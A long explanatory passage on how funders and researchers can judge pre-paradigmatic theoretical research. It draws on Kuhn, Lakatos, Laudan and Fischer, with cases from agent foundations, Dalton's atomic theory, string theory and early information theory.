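# How to judge the productivity of pre-paradigmatic theoretical research programmes

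## What is pre-paradigmatic theory, and why is it hard to judge?

A research programme is a series of theories and results that share core ideas and that one or more groups develop over years. Some programmes consist almost entirely of definitions, theorems and arguments. If such a programme is in a mature field, an outsider can find out how it is going by asking people who work in the field. Number theorists, for instance, mostly agree on which problems are open, what would count as solving one, and whether a given proof works. Researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field do not share the concepts, methods and model solutions they would need to judge one another's work, so a funder who asks five of them whether a new paper matters may get five answers that rest on different premises. The funder still has to decide, usually long before the work has any application.

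### A field before its first paradigm

The term comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. A paradigm in Kuhn's narrower sense is a concrete achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that impressed people enough to draw them away from rival approaches and left them plenty of problems to work on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* says such an achievement gives the people who accept it new puzzles, ways of attacking them, and a standard for measuring the quality of a proposed solution, which is what an evaluator of pre-paradigmatic work misses most.

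Kuhn's chapter *The Route to Normal Science* describes optics before it had a paradigm. Before Newton, some writers took light to be particles that bodies give off, others a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others an interaction between the medium and something the eye emits. Each school stressed the observations its own theory explained best, and either made ad hoc adjustments to handle the rest or left them for later. Because writers had no shared beliefs to take for granted, they each rebuilt the subject from its foundations, and in their books they argued with the other schools about as much as they described nature. Similarly, in the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters, even though most of the experimenters read each other's work.

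One group of these "electricians" thought of electricity as a fluid that flows through conductors. Their theory could barely explain the known facts of attraction and repulsion, but it gave several of them the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar in the 1740s. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then did more than any other argument to win over the field. A referee in 1740 who scored the schools by how many known effects each could explain would have had no clear reason to back the fluid theorists.

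Kuhn wrote that in pre-paradigmatic periods "evidence of progress, except within schools, is very hard to find". A school's members can always see progress, because any successful refinement adds to what people who share their premises already accept. Kuhn remarked that someone who says philosophy makes no progress means that there are still Aristotelians, not that Aristotelianism has failed to advance. So a programme's members, if asked, will tend to say sincerely that they are making progress, whatever the programme is worth.

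In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn took back part of this. He now thought that the early schools do have paradigms, in the sense of shared beliefs and examples, but lack the kind that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solutions, and guarantees that a really clever practitioner will succeed. On this revised view, a single group in a pre-paradigmatic field can be orderly and confident while the field has no way to rank it against other groups.

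Kuhn also set mathematics aside as a subject that has had firm paradigms since prehistory. People who build mathematical theories of a new subject inherit a very good standard for whether a proof is correct, but they have no standard for whether what they proved bears on the subject.

### Agent foundations, and a disputed label

The running present-day example is agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment, which is the attempt to make AI systems do what people actually want. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a discussion among people in the area, defines it roughly as conceptual and formal work towards understanding the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. Typical questions are what makes something an agent, and how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Early work drew mainly on decision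 theory and logic, and much of it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose theoretical research a large funder once formally evaluated. The area is now broader. One current group, Dovetail, says in *Our research agenda* that it aims to deconfuse researchers about AI and help form the paradigm for agent foundations. It presents its agenda as a wiki because, as Alex Altair explains in *About this wiki*, a field that is both pre-paradigmatic and interdisciplinary is hard to present in a linear order.

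Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* uses "pre-paradigmatic" in a sense close to Kuhn's, to mean that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. It adds that they do agree, more or less, on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. Others use the word more loosely, and people in alignment circles often complain that most of those who use it have never read Kuhn. The complaint has some merit. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* credits Kuhn with the view that all research in a pre-paradigmatic field is fact-gathering, done mostly at random. Kuhn said only that early fact-gathering is much more nearly random than what comes later, and he credited the rival schools of optics with significant contributions to the concepts and techniques that Newton drew on.

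In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) argued that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations go on inside trained neural networks, inherited a whole paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism. That paradigm included ideas (networks represent things, and spread a representation over many neurons), methods (find the input that excites a neuron most, or disable a part and see what breaks) and a notion of what counts as a publishable result. Sharkey granted that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic. One commenter, Adam Shai, guessed that people who use the word mostly mean that the field has no good paradigm right now. Another asked what else to call a field without a remotely satisfactory one.

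This dispute is partly about terminology, and Sharkey doubted that it matters much to working researchers. It does matter to evaluators, because referees in a field with no shared standard disagree about what a good result is, while referees who share a poor standard agree and may all be wrong. Adding more referees solves neither problem, and a funder who sees strong agreement should find out where the standard came from before relying on that agreement.

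### Output, progress and usefulness

People who ask whether a theoretical programme is productive may be asking about its output, its progress or its usefulness. Output is the papers and theorems it produces. Progress is settling or sharpening the questions it exists to answer. Usefulness is what other people can do with its results. In this report, productivity means the rate of progress, although output is much easier to count.

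A toy case shows how far apart these can come. Suppose a group wants to know which systems have goals. It models a system as a policy $\pi$, a rule that picks an action for each history of observations, and proposes that a system has a goal if its policy is optimal for some reward function $R$. A theorem follows at once: every system has a goal. Take any $\pi$, and let $R$ pay 1 whenever the action taken is the one $\pi$ would pick, and 0 otherwise. If each step's reward counts for $\gamma$ times the one before it, with $0 < \gamma < 1$, then $\pi$ earns

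$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is the most any policy can earn, so $\pi$ is optimal. A rock, whose policy is to do nothing, is thus a perfect pursuer of the goal of doing nothing.

This first theorem is progress, though not the kind the group hoped for. It shows that the proposed definition does not distinguish goal-directed systems from rocks, which makes the question more precise. Suppose the group then keeps the definition and proves the theorem again for randomised policies, continuous time, limited-memory systems and pairs of systems. The four proofs are correct and referees accept all the papers, but nobody learns anything more about which systems have goals or can build or predict anything new. A funder who counted papers would wrongly conclude that the programme was speeding up.

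Theoretical progress can also come well before it is useful. In the dialogue *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, Altair recalls how mathematicians in the early twentieth century tried to define what they all meant by an "effective method", a calculation that a person could carry out. They proposed several formal definitions. Then Alan Turing described an idealised machine that follows instructions step by step. Other mathematicians found his description compelling, and over the next few years they proved that the rival definitions were either equivalent to it or narrower. This settled the question in the 1930s, before general-purpose electronic computers existed.

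Altair offers this as a model of what success in agent foundations would look like. When Elizabeth asks whether the field has reached the point of reducing anyone's confusion, Altair answers "Oh, no". This is one practitioner's offhand reply, and others in the field might well answer differently. Still, Altair has good reason to be generous about the field, which already has a fair number of theorems.

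### Why the usual checks fail

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" domains, they check whether a clear metric has improved, such as how well a language model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, the questions are fuzzier (was this a good experiment? does the hypothesis fit the data?), but evaluators can rely heavily on repeated contact with experiment and on formal methods like those mathematicians use to check a proof. He includes mathematics in this group. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, has neither support. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing about it, and they can't look up the answer afterwards. Carlsmith judges humanity's record of evaluating such work to be fairly weak.

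Whether research counts as conceptual depends on the checks available when someone needs a verdict, not on how abstract the thinking was. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could test it and check the mathematics, so for Carlsmith it does not count as conceptual research. Work can also change category. Some ideas about how AI systems might deceive their trainers began as pure argument and became testable as the systems improved.

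Carlsmith's list of conceptual alignment research includes several attempts to formalise agency and a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on reasoning under logical uncertainty. These are mathematical papers, and he has just put mathematics among the things people evaluate well. They still belong on the list because proof checking, which a computer can do, shows only that a theorem is true. The rock theorem above would pass any such check. Whether a theorem is the one people needed depends on whether its definitions capture what they were confused about, and that can be judged only by argument.

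*Sequent* announces a new organisation that plans to automate much of its alignment research. Its founders hold that theory gives better filters for deciding which automated work is promising, and that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". That seems right when the question is already well stated, but proofs help less with choosing how to state it. If automation makes theorems easy to produce, funders will learn even less from counting them than they do now.

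Prediction, the ordinary test in science, often does not apply to pre-paradigmatic theory. Altair points out that one can directly check how fast an apple falls, whereas a definition of "effective method" predicts no measurement and is justified by being useful to people. He expects that if agent foundations ever gets a paradigm, it will come from a framework that everyone reads and recognises as right. But he concedes that people can feel deconfused while their beliefs make no sense, which makes recognition an unreliable test. A commenter on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* expects such shared recognition to be rare. Groups agree quite easily that something which did not work now works, whatever they think of the inventor's ideas, but their members start from such different pictures of the subject that they seldom all lose the same confusion at once. The commenter allows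 that the work on effective methods was an exception.

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work's output from evaluating the process behind it. One can judge a string theory textbook by trying to follow its claims, or by asking about its authors' reputation and who reviewed it. Funders who cannot follow the claims reasonably rely on reputation. In an established science, reputation ultimately rests on results that someone checked, but in a pre-paradigmatic field it rests largely on the opinions of colleagues who also had only argument to go on. Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good. However, he also says that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as a strong argument or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the answers. Expert opinion may therefore be a better guide to whether a piece of work is competent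 than to whether the programme behind it is making progress.

### Who has to judge, and what they must decide

Funders decide whether to start paying for a programme, whether to renew, and when to stop. Each time, they are judging whether the work deserves pursuit, which is a lower bar than accepting its theories as true. The sums are no longer trivial. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, ran the £30 million Alignment Project, and members of Sequent's founding team come from the group that ran it. Some theorists ask funders not to hold such work to the usual tests. One participant in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* calls it a real mistake to demand legible feedback loops and a clear path to impact from everyone, because many great scientists worked without them. The same person would welcome such demands once the field has more of a foundation. The example of great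 scientists is thin evidence because it leaves out those who worked the same way and found nothing.

Hiring committees have an easier problem than grant committees because they are judging a person. A hard theorem proved inside a doubtful programme is still good evidence that the candidate can prove hard theorems, so output should count for more in hiring than in grant decisions. Sequent is aiming for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and its recruiters will have to distinguish candidates' technical strength from their sense of which problems matter. A committee drawn from one school may confuse good judgement about problems with agreement with its own views.

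Researchers choosing a topic risk years of their own work. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to make that choice. Researchers can read the proofs and, unlike funders, can tell whether they themselves understand the subject better than they did a year ago. The commenter who doubted that groups often resolve a confusion together thinks individuals should mostly be guided by that. But outsiders will still look for solved problems, so the same commenter advises researchers to occasionally ask how likely their ideas are to solve a problem that other people would recognise.

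## When is a theory worth pursuing before it is confirmed?

A new theory has nearly always passed fewer tests than its established rivals, because scientists have had less time to test it. If they worked only on the best-tested theories, no new theory could gather the evidence it needs to compete. Philosophers call this the problem of innovation. Enno Fischer's *Scientific Promise* (2026) quotes a 1981 version by Paul Feyerabend, who wrote that refusing to pursue an idea without some guarantee of its performance is "putting the cart before the horse", since only research on the idea could supply the guarantee.

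Hans Reichenbach and other logical positivists left the question of which theories to pursue to historians and psychologists, which gives funders no guidance. Larry Laudan gave a more useful answer in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, much of the research favoured stomach acid, so their idea was worth testing well before there was good reason to believe it. Conversely, an accepted result may leave little to pursue. David Hilbert's work on the algebraic theory of invariants was a great success but marked the end of a research programme, whereas the structure of DNA opened a whole field.

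A theory has to meet a lower bar to be worth pursuing than to be accepted, but the criteria must also be different. King (2025) points out in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* that if scientists applied the same criteria with a lower threshold, the established theory would still beat the new one every time. A funder with one grant to give needs a criterion on which a poorly tested theory can rank above an established one.

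### Atoms against affinities

Laudan's own example was the atomic theory that the English chemist John Dalton published in 1808. The established theory held that each substance has a stronger affinity for some substances than for others, and displaces weaker partners from their compounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*, Étienne Geoffroy drew up a table of these affinities in 1718, and chemists used increasingly detailed tables to organise what they knew and to look for new reactions. Many also believed that forces between atoms caused the affinities, but this belief made no difference to their laboratory work. In a passage reproduced in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, Dalton called the usual view of particles and their attraction satisfactory but complained that "we have hitherto made no use of it".

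Dalton supposed that all atoms of an element weigh the same and that they join in small fixed numbers. Three grams of carbon combine with four grams of oxygen to make one gas and with eight grams to make another. If atoms do not split, the two amounts of oxygen must form a simple whole-number ratio, here 1 to 2. Dalton predicted that this would hold whenever two elements form more than one compound, and experimenters soon confirmed it.

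Dalton's theory also gave him no way to find out how many atoms of each element a compound contained. Water contains eight times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight, so an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom if water is HO, and 16 times as much if it is H₂O. Dalton adopted a rule that formulas are as simple as possible, which led him to choose HO, the wrong formula. Scientists did not universally accept his atoms until about a century later, as Distillations' *John Dalton and the Scientific Method* notes.

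### Judging by the record

Imre Lakatos, the philosopher who made "research programme" a standard term around 1970, described a programme as a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain away problems after the fact.

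By this test Dalton's chemistry was progressive but his physics was not. Dalton thought that an atmosphere of heat surrounds every atom, and in 1810 he added that atoms of different gases differ in size, to explain why mixed gases stay evenly mixed. Chalmers, in *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science*, notes that nothing else supported this assumption and that Dalton himself violated it several times. Other chemists soon kept the chemistry and dropped the physics, but Dalton never separated them. An evaluator in 1810 could have called the programme progressive or degenerating, depending on whether they counted the physics as part of it.

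Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme may recover, so a scientist can reasonably stay with it while being honest about its record. He also thought research foundations should refuse to fund it. Lakatos never set a time limit for recovery, and Feyerabend objected that without one the advice is empty, since anyone entitled to wait one year is entitled to wait another.

Laudan argues that we should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems in total, but that it is always rational to pursue the one that is now solving new problems fastest. On his reading, chemists in Dalton's day had reason to accept affinity theory, which had a century of successes, and to pursue atomic theory, which had started an active programme to work out relative atomic weights.

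Chalmers disputes the second half. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius had argued by 1815 that everything testable in Dalton's theory was already in the laws of proportion, which chemists could use without mentioning atoms. Chalmers agrees, and adds that Dalton's volumes give the atomic make-up of each compound last, after the chemistry is done. (He also co-wrote the encyclopedia's entry on atomism, so its similar verdict is not independent support.) But he grants that the law of multiple proportions was new when Dalton derived it from his theory. The dispute is therefore about which discoveries to credit to a theory. Atomism scores well if we count those it suggested, but close to zero if we count only those that nobody could have made without it. For deciding what to pursue, the first rule seems right, since a funder wants the discoveries even if the theory later proves dispensable.

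Fischer raises further problems for Laudan's criterion:

- A new programme has no record. In 1803, when Dalton's notebooks already held atomic weights, atomism had no rate of progress for anyone to compare. Laudan can explain why the tenth chemist joined but not why the first one started.
- Past rates need not continue. Whether they will is exactly what the funder wants to know.
- The verdict depends on the interval. Particle physicists have found no new fundamental particle since the Higgs boson in 2012, which looks like stagnation. Over the past century the same programme looks like a triumph. Laudan did not specify which interval to use.

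A programme may also be slow because hardly anyone works on it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of general relativity, which flourished for about a decade after 1915, stagnated outside the mainstream from roughly 1925 to 1955, and then revived. A funder in 1950 who judged programmes by their speed would have rejected it. Dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers would partly correct for this. But people remember this case because the theory recovered, and it doesn't show how many slow, neglected programmes deserved their neglect.

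Some of the difficulty in judging progress is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* compares scientific inquiry to a journey whose destination we don't know. Real progress means getting closer to that destination, so we have to estimate it from the evidence gathered so far.

### Judging by what is left to do

Ernan McMullin proposed in 1976 that evaluators should judge a theory's past successes separately from its future promise. He called the successes its proven fertility, which bears on whether to accept the theory. Its untested fertility is the likelihood that it will lead to interesting extensions, solve outstanding problems or open new territory, and this bears on whether to pursue it. In 1808, affinity theory plainly had more proven fertility than Dalton's theory, but Dalton's arguably had more untested fertility because it gave chemists a table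 of atomic weights to fill in.

McMullin did not say how to detect untested fertility, though, and Dalton's case shows how hard that is. According to the encyclopedia's entry on atomism, the first atomic theory with evidence independent of what it was designed to explain was the kinetic theory of gases, which James Clerk Maxwell developed from 1859. It treats a gas as colliding molecules, and it correctly predicted that a gas's viscosity does not depend on its density. Dalton thought that the atoms in a gas stayed still and repelled one another, so he had ruled out the approach that finally made the case for atoms.

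In 1992, Laurie Anne Whitt tried to make both halves more specific. Her historical indices are conceptual viability, meaning that researchers have refined the theory's concepts by using them, and empirical fertility, meaning that its solutions have become more accurate or more numerous without ad hoc patches. Her formal indices concern the work researchers can now do with the theory. They are a good analogy and an experimental strategy, which consists of auxiliary assumptions and instruments that make the theory testable. Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the Solar System was a good analogy because physicists understood the Solar System well, could match sun to nucleus and planets to electrons, and did not yet know how far the likeness went.

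Affinity theory does far better than Dalton's theory on Whitt's historical indices. Dalton's results on the formal indices are mixed. His strategy was to weigh the elements in each compound and assume the simplest formula. But Whitt holds that a strategy is only as promising as the evidence behind it is varied, and Dalton's simplicity rule rested mainly on his belief that like atoms repel. He also drew an analogy between the heat around an atom and the air around the Earth, which was vivid and open-ended but proved unproductive. An evaluator could have discovered that the match was loose by applying one of Whitt's tests, which is to ask exactly what corresponds to what.

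Duerr and Fischer start from costs and benefits. They want evaluators to ask what a pursuit could add to knowledge, what it would cost, who is judging, and how to weigh one against the other. Fischer's later book writes the idea as a formula. The pursuit-worthiness of a project $R$ is

$$PW(R) = \sum_i p(O_i)\,G(O_i) - C(R),$$

where $p(O_i)$ is the chance of outcome $O_i$ if the project goes ahead, $G(O_i)$ is what that outcome would add to knowledge, and $C(R)$ is the cost.

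Invented numbers can illustrate how this handles the problem of innovation. Suppose extending an established theory has a 90% chance of a gain worth 2 and costs 1. Its score is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. A new theory has a 10% chance of being right, which would be worth 40, and learning that it is wrong would be worth 1. Testing it costs 2. Its score is 4 + 0.9 − 2 = 2.9, so testing it is the better investment even though the theory is probably false. But if its chance of being right is 3%, its score drops to 0.17, below that of the established theory, and nobody can reliably tell a 3% chance from a 10% chance for an idea that is a year old.

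Fischer agrees that real calculations are mostly impossible. In their joint account, he and Duerr replace the numbers with a judgement about a theory's virtues. Virtues such as accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to unify separate subjects indicate benefits, while simplicity and continuity with what people already know indicate that the theory will take few resources to pursue. On this view, Dalton's theory took few resources because chemists were already weighing things, and it explained the laws of proportion. But it needed as many kinds of matter as there are elements, whereas atomists from Democritus to Newton had assumed one, and it did not explain why substances combine at all. Competent judges can rank these virtues differently. Chalmers reports that Paul Needham counts the missing explanation as a serious defect, while Chalmers himself thinks Dalton was wise to avoid a question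 that nobody could then investigate.

Duerr and Fischer accept such disagreement but expect it to be limited. They think evaluators should adjust their ranking of virtues until it fits their general views about science and the achievements they admire, such as relativity or the modern synthesis in evolutionary biology, and that most scientists admire the same achievements. That is plausible in physics, but a pre-paradigmatic field has no such achievements of its own. Evaluators can borrow examples from other fields, but someone who takes Turing's definition of computation as the model will want quite different things from a theory of agency than someone who takes Darwin's work.

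Jamie Shaw goes further and argues that for research with no practical deadline we should treat all proposals as equally likely to lead to success, so that choosing among them is a matter of taste. Fischer replies that foundational research has deadlines too, because researchers drift away from a line of work that keeps failing to produce results, and the results may then never arrive. This shows that funders need criteria for choosing such research, though they may not have any.

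### The experiments a theory needs

Fischer mainly criticizes this literature for neglecting experiments. Most proposed signs of promise refer to solving empirical problems, which a theory can do only if someone can run the relevant tests at a reasonable cost. So a theory's promise depends partly on how promising the experiments on it are, including whether they would give a clear signal and whether they can reuse existing equipment and skills.

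This criterion favours Dalton most clearly. Claude-Louis Berthollet had pointed out that any attraction measured in a laboratory depends on temperature, the quantities present and the unknown arrangements of huge numbers of atoms, so chemists could not use it to work out the forces between individual atoms. Dalton ignored those forces and studied weights, which any chemist with a balance could measure. The affinity tables remained useful, but chemists had no prospect of experiments on the theory of atomic forces behind them.

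Recent particle physics shows the same dependence. For decades many physicists thought that the Higgs boson's mass would require suspiciously precise tuning unless new particles existed at energies not far above it. This "naturalness" argument made supersymmetry, a theory that predicts such particles, look promising, and supersymmetry in turn made naturalness look like a sound principle. Fischer notes that critics suspected each idea's credibility rested on the other. The continued absence of new particles at the Large Hadron Collider finally weakened both. A purely theoretical programme whose ideas support one another just as neatly has no comparable experiment to test them.

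King reports that many physicists, with no higher-energy machine due for decades, then turned to narrow, complicated and ad hoc models because existing detectors can test them or because they are radically new. He argues that this was rational because, although these models are no more believable than the elegant ones were, pursuing them makes better use of the available equipment. If he is right, there may be no general ranking of the virtues that make a theory worth pursuing, since the best choice changes with the available instruments.

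### String theory and the meaning of support

String theory replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings and is meant to describe gravity together with the other forces. Its distinctive effects probably appear only at energies far beyond the reach of any accelerator. Fischer cites an estimate that, with current technology, a collider would have to be about a tenth as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to reach the scale at which gravity significantly affects particles. Yet many physicists have worked on the theory for decades, and some have great confidence in it.

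In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid defended physicists' confidence in string theory with three arguments. First, physicists have searched hard for another theory that does the same job and have not found one. Second, string theory has turned out to explain things it was not built to explain. Third, earlier theories in the same tradition that had this kind of support, above all the Standard Model of particle physics, went on to pass their tests. Dawid holds that such facts are a form of confirmation because they raise the probability that the theory is right.

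The first argument is probabilistically sound, but its strength depends on how likely physicists were to find rival theories if any existed. Suppose there are even odds that one theory or ten equally good theories could meet the known constraints, and that exactly one of them is true. The theory in hand then has a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Now suppose physicists search for rivals and find none. If they had a 20% chance of missing all nine rivals when those rivals existed, the probability rises to 0.85. If they had a 90% chance of missing them, it rises only to 0.57.

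Critics dispute both the premises of Dawid's argument and his use of the word "confirmation". Carlo Rovelli, who works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, does not accept that string theory has no alternatives. He also argues that scientists have always used non-empirical arguments to decide what to work on, and that calling this confirmation blurs the difference between a hopeful theory and a reliable one. George Ellis and Joe Silk warned in *Nature* in 2014 that exempting theories from experimental tests would damage public trust in science. Duerr and Fischer do not count the judgement that a theory is worth pursuing as confirmation of any kind. They cite a similar criticism by Cabrera, who treated Dawid's arguments as reasons for pursuing a theory.

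The critics have the stronger case on funding, because reasons to believe a theory can differ from reasons to pursue it. Ease of testing, for example, is an excellent reason to work on a theory but doesn't make it more likely to be true. The lack of known rivals to string theory should make us somewhat more confident in it if the search for them was good. It is also a reason to fund more searching, especially if most of the able people have been working on strings. A funder who treated Dawid's first argument as confirmation might cut the search that the argument depends on.

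### Theories that predict nothing yet

String theory at least predicts roughly where its effects would appear. Much pre-paradigmatic theory makes no predictions, so several of the criteria are hard to apply to it.

| Criterion | What an evaluator can still use |
|---|---|
| Lakatos: progressive programmes | Whether the programme has a definite plan for its next steps; not the count of new facts |
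| Laudan: rate of progress | Conceptual problems solved, if evaluators agree which ones matter |
| McMullin: fertility | Untested fertility, as an informed guess |
| Whitt: indices of promise | Conceptual viability and analogies; not empirical fertility or experimental strategies |
| Duerr and Fischer: virtues | Consistency, coherence, simplicity, suggestiveness; not accuracy |
| Fischer: promise of experiments | Only a forecast of whether tests will become possible |

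Some of the usable entries are easier to satisfy than others. Almost any competent group can produce a consistent theory and a plan for its next paper. Duerr and Fischer also count "the proof of substantial theorems" as a benefit, but whether a theorem counts depends on what "substantial" means. The group in the toy case that kept proving new versions of its theorem about rocks would satisfy all three.

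Conceptual viability is more demanding, because it requires a theory's concepts to have changed as researchers used them. Suppose a group learns from the rock theorem that its definition of a goal is empty, because even rocks have goals under it. If the group then finds a definition that excludes rocks but not people, it has passed a test it could have failed. Evaluators can look for this kind of revision without waiting for a prediction.

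A theorist can sometimes choose a conjecture that would be informative whether it is true or false. A proof would settle one part of the original question, and a counterexample would show which assumption has to go. Physicists were in a similar position before 2012. They had strong theoretical reasons to think that the Large Hadron Collider would find either the Higgs boson or some other new phenomenon in its place, so they expected to learn something either way. If neither a proof nor a counterexample would change what a research group does next, it is hard to see why anyone should fund the work.

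## How did information theory look in its first decades?

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded information theory with a paper he published in 1948. Engineers found almost no use for its most famous theorem for about twenty years, and they took another twenty-five years to get close to the limit it describes. People in the field recorded many opinions in the meantime, so we can check which signs of progress someone could have read correctly at the time.

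### What Shannon proved

Before 1948, communication engineers had a problem that none of them had managed to formulate, as Shannon's colleague John Pierce recalled in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973). They also had no unit for what they were sending. Varshney, in *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory*, quotes Jerome Wiesner of MIT, who in 1953 compared them to petroleum engineers with no gallon to measure by. Shannon gave them the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers.

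He then worked out how fast bits can get through noise. Suppose a channel flips one in ten binary digits. If the sender repeats every digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, but the speed falls to a third. With five repetitions, the error rate is about 0.9% and the speed is a fifth. With this scheme, errors vanish only as the speed drops to zero. According to Varshney, engineers who reasoned this way concluded that a noisy enough channel could carry nothing.

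Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity. At any rate below capacity, some code makes the error rate as low as one likes, and at any rate above it no code does. If a channel flips a fraction $p$ of the digits, its capacity per digit is

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is about 0.53 when $p = 0.1$. The sender can therefore keep more than half of the full speed, whether they want one error in a thousand or one in a billion.

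A code assigns a string of digits, called a codeword, to each possible message. Shannon proved that good codes exist without constructing one. He imagined choosing the codewords at random, and showed that the error rate, averaged over all the codes this could produce, becomes tiny as the codewords get longer. At least one of these codes must do as well as the average, and in fact nearly all of them are good.

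Engineers still had nothing to build. A receiver has to work out which codeword the sender used, and because a random code has no structure to exploit, it must compare the noisy signal with every codeword. The codewords also have to be long, because no short code can achieve a low error rate near capacity, a result that Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, credit to Peter Elias in 1955. A codeword that carries 100 bits is one of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A machine that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to decode one codeword.

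The codes that people could decode performed much worse. In *Coding and its application in space communications* (1970), David Forney, an engineer at the Codex Corporation, recorded coding theorists' folk theorem about this: "All codes are good, except those we can think of."

### A gap that anyone could calculate

For a channel with bandwidth $W$ and the simplest kind of random noise, white Gaussian noise, Shannon's capacity in bits per second is

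$$C = W \log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR}),$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Engineers usually compare systems by $E_b/N_0$, the energy they spend on each bit relative to the density of the noise. If a system sends $\eta$ bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, then $\mathrm{SNR} = \eta\,E_b/N_0$, and staying below capacity requires

$$\frac{E_b}{N_0} > \frac{2^\eta - 1}{\eta}.$$

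The right-hand side shrinks toward $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ as the sender spreads the signal over more bandwidth. No system can do better than this limit, which in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm) is about −1.6 dB.

A sender who uses no code needs $E_b/N_0 \approx 9.1$, or 9.6 dB, to get the error rate down to 1 in 100,000. That is 11.2 dB above the theoretical minimum, or about 13 times as much energy per bit. If the sender has no extra bandwidth to spread into, the minimum is 1.8 dB and the gap is still 7.8 dB, a factor of six.

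This makes information theory an easier case than most of the programmes a funder has to judge. Anyone could measure in decibels how far a new code fell short of a known limit, even in years when every code performed badly. The limit was also of some use before anyone came near it. Pierce remarked that ingenious people stopped inventing transmission schemes equivalent to perpetual motion.

### What people said at the time

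The probabilist Joseph Doob reviewed Shannon's paper in 1949. AMS's *Happy Birthday, Claude Shannon* reprints the review, which is mostly a careful summary, including the theorem about noise. Near the end, Doob called the discussion suggestive rather than mathematical, and wrote that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". In a 2002 memorial by Golomb, Berlekamp and colleagues, *Claude Elwood Shannon (1916–2001)*, Thomas Cover reports that Doob later took this back many times.

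Doob had some reason to complain about Shannon's rigour, since several of the proofs were outlines and mathematicians needed more than thirty years to prove one of the theorems in full generality. But all of Shannon's claims turned out to be correct, so doubts about rigour were a poor guide to whether the theory was worth pursuing. Pierce thought Doob had missed the theory's importance to engineers.

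Golomb recalls that some engineers had the opposite complaint, that the paper, with its 23 theorems, was too mathematical and theoretical. Bell Labs tolerated Shannon's work but did not encourage it, because it seemed to have no practical benefit for AT&T, the telephone company that owned the laboratory.

Varshney collects more specific complaints from the next few years. A survey of progress in radio in 1952 concluded that drastic attempts to approach the ideal rate led to excessively complicated apparatus. In 1955 two engineers studying how to send messages of about ten digits over telephone lines found that one code had little advantage over another for messages this short. Shannon had conceded in 1950 that one idea from the theory was too complicated to use in telephone exchanges. These assessments were fair, given the equipment people could build at the time.

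Edgar Gilbert of Bell Labs raised a different sort of objection in 1952. Shannon's theorem limits only the average error rate, so a code that satisfies it might still garble a few particular messages most of the time, which would be unacceptable for telephone numbers. If the average error rate is $\varepsilon$, at most half of the codewords can have an error rate above $2\varepsilon$, so discarding the worse half fixes the problem and loses one bit per block. Jacob Wolfowitz, partly in response to Gilbert, published a theorem in 1957 that covers every codeword individually. A proof was enough to answer Gilbert, but answering the complaint about equipment required a practical decoder.

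Meanwhile the theory became fashionable. *Information Theory and the Digital Age*, by Aftab, Cheung and colleagues, describes a 1956 symposium in London whose participants came from fields as different as animal welfare and political theory. One author proposed analysing birdsong with information theory, and some researchers added the term to their work hoping to attract funding. Shannon complained in *The Bandwagon* (1956) that the subject had "certainly been sold, if not oversold". He called it "certainly no panacea for the communication engineer" and asked his colleagues for a few first-rate papers instead of many half-finished ones.

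An evaluator who went by popularity in 1956 would have rated the programme very highly, mostly for work that led nowhere. But Forney wrote in 1970 that the lack of any working system had for many years been somewhat embarrassing to the field. Engineering conventions regularly held sessions on progress in information theory, and the talks tended to confirm practical people's suspicion that the theory would be of no use to them.

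### Minimum distance

Coding theorists needed codes with enough structure for a machine to decode. For the first two decades, most of them looked for that structure in algebra and judged a code mainly by its minimum distance.

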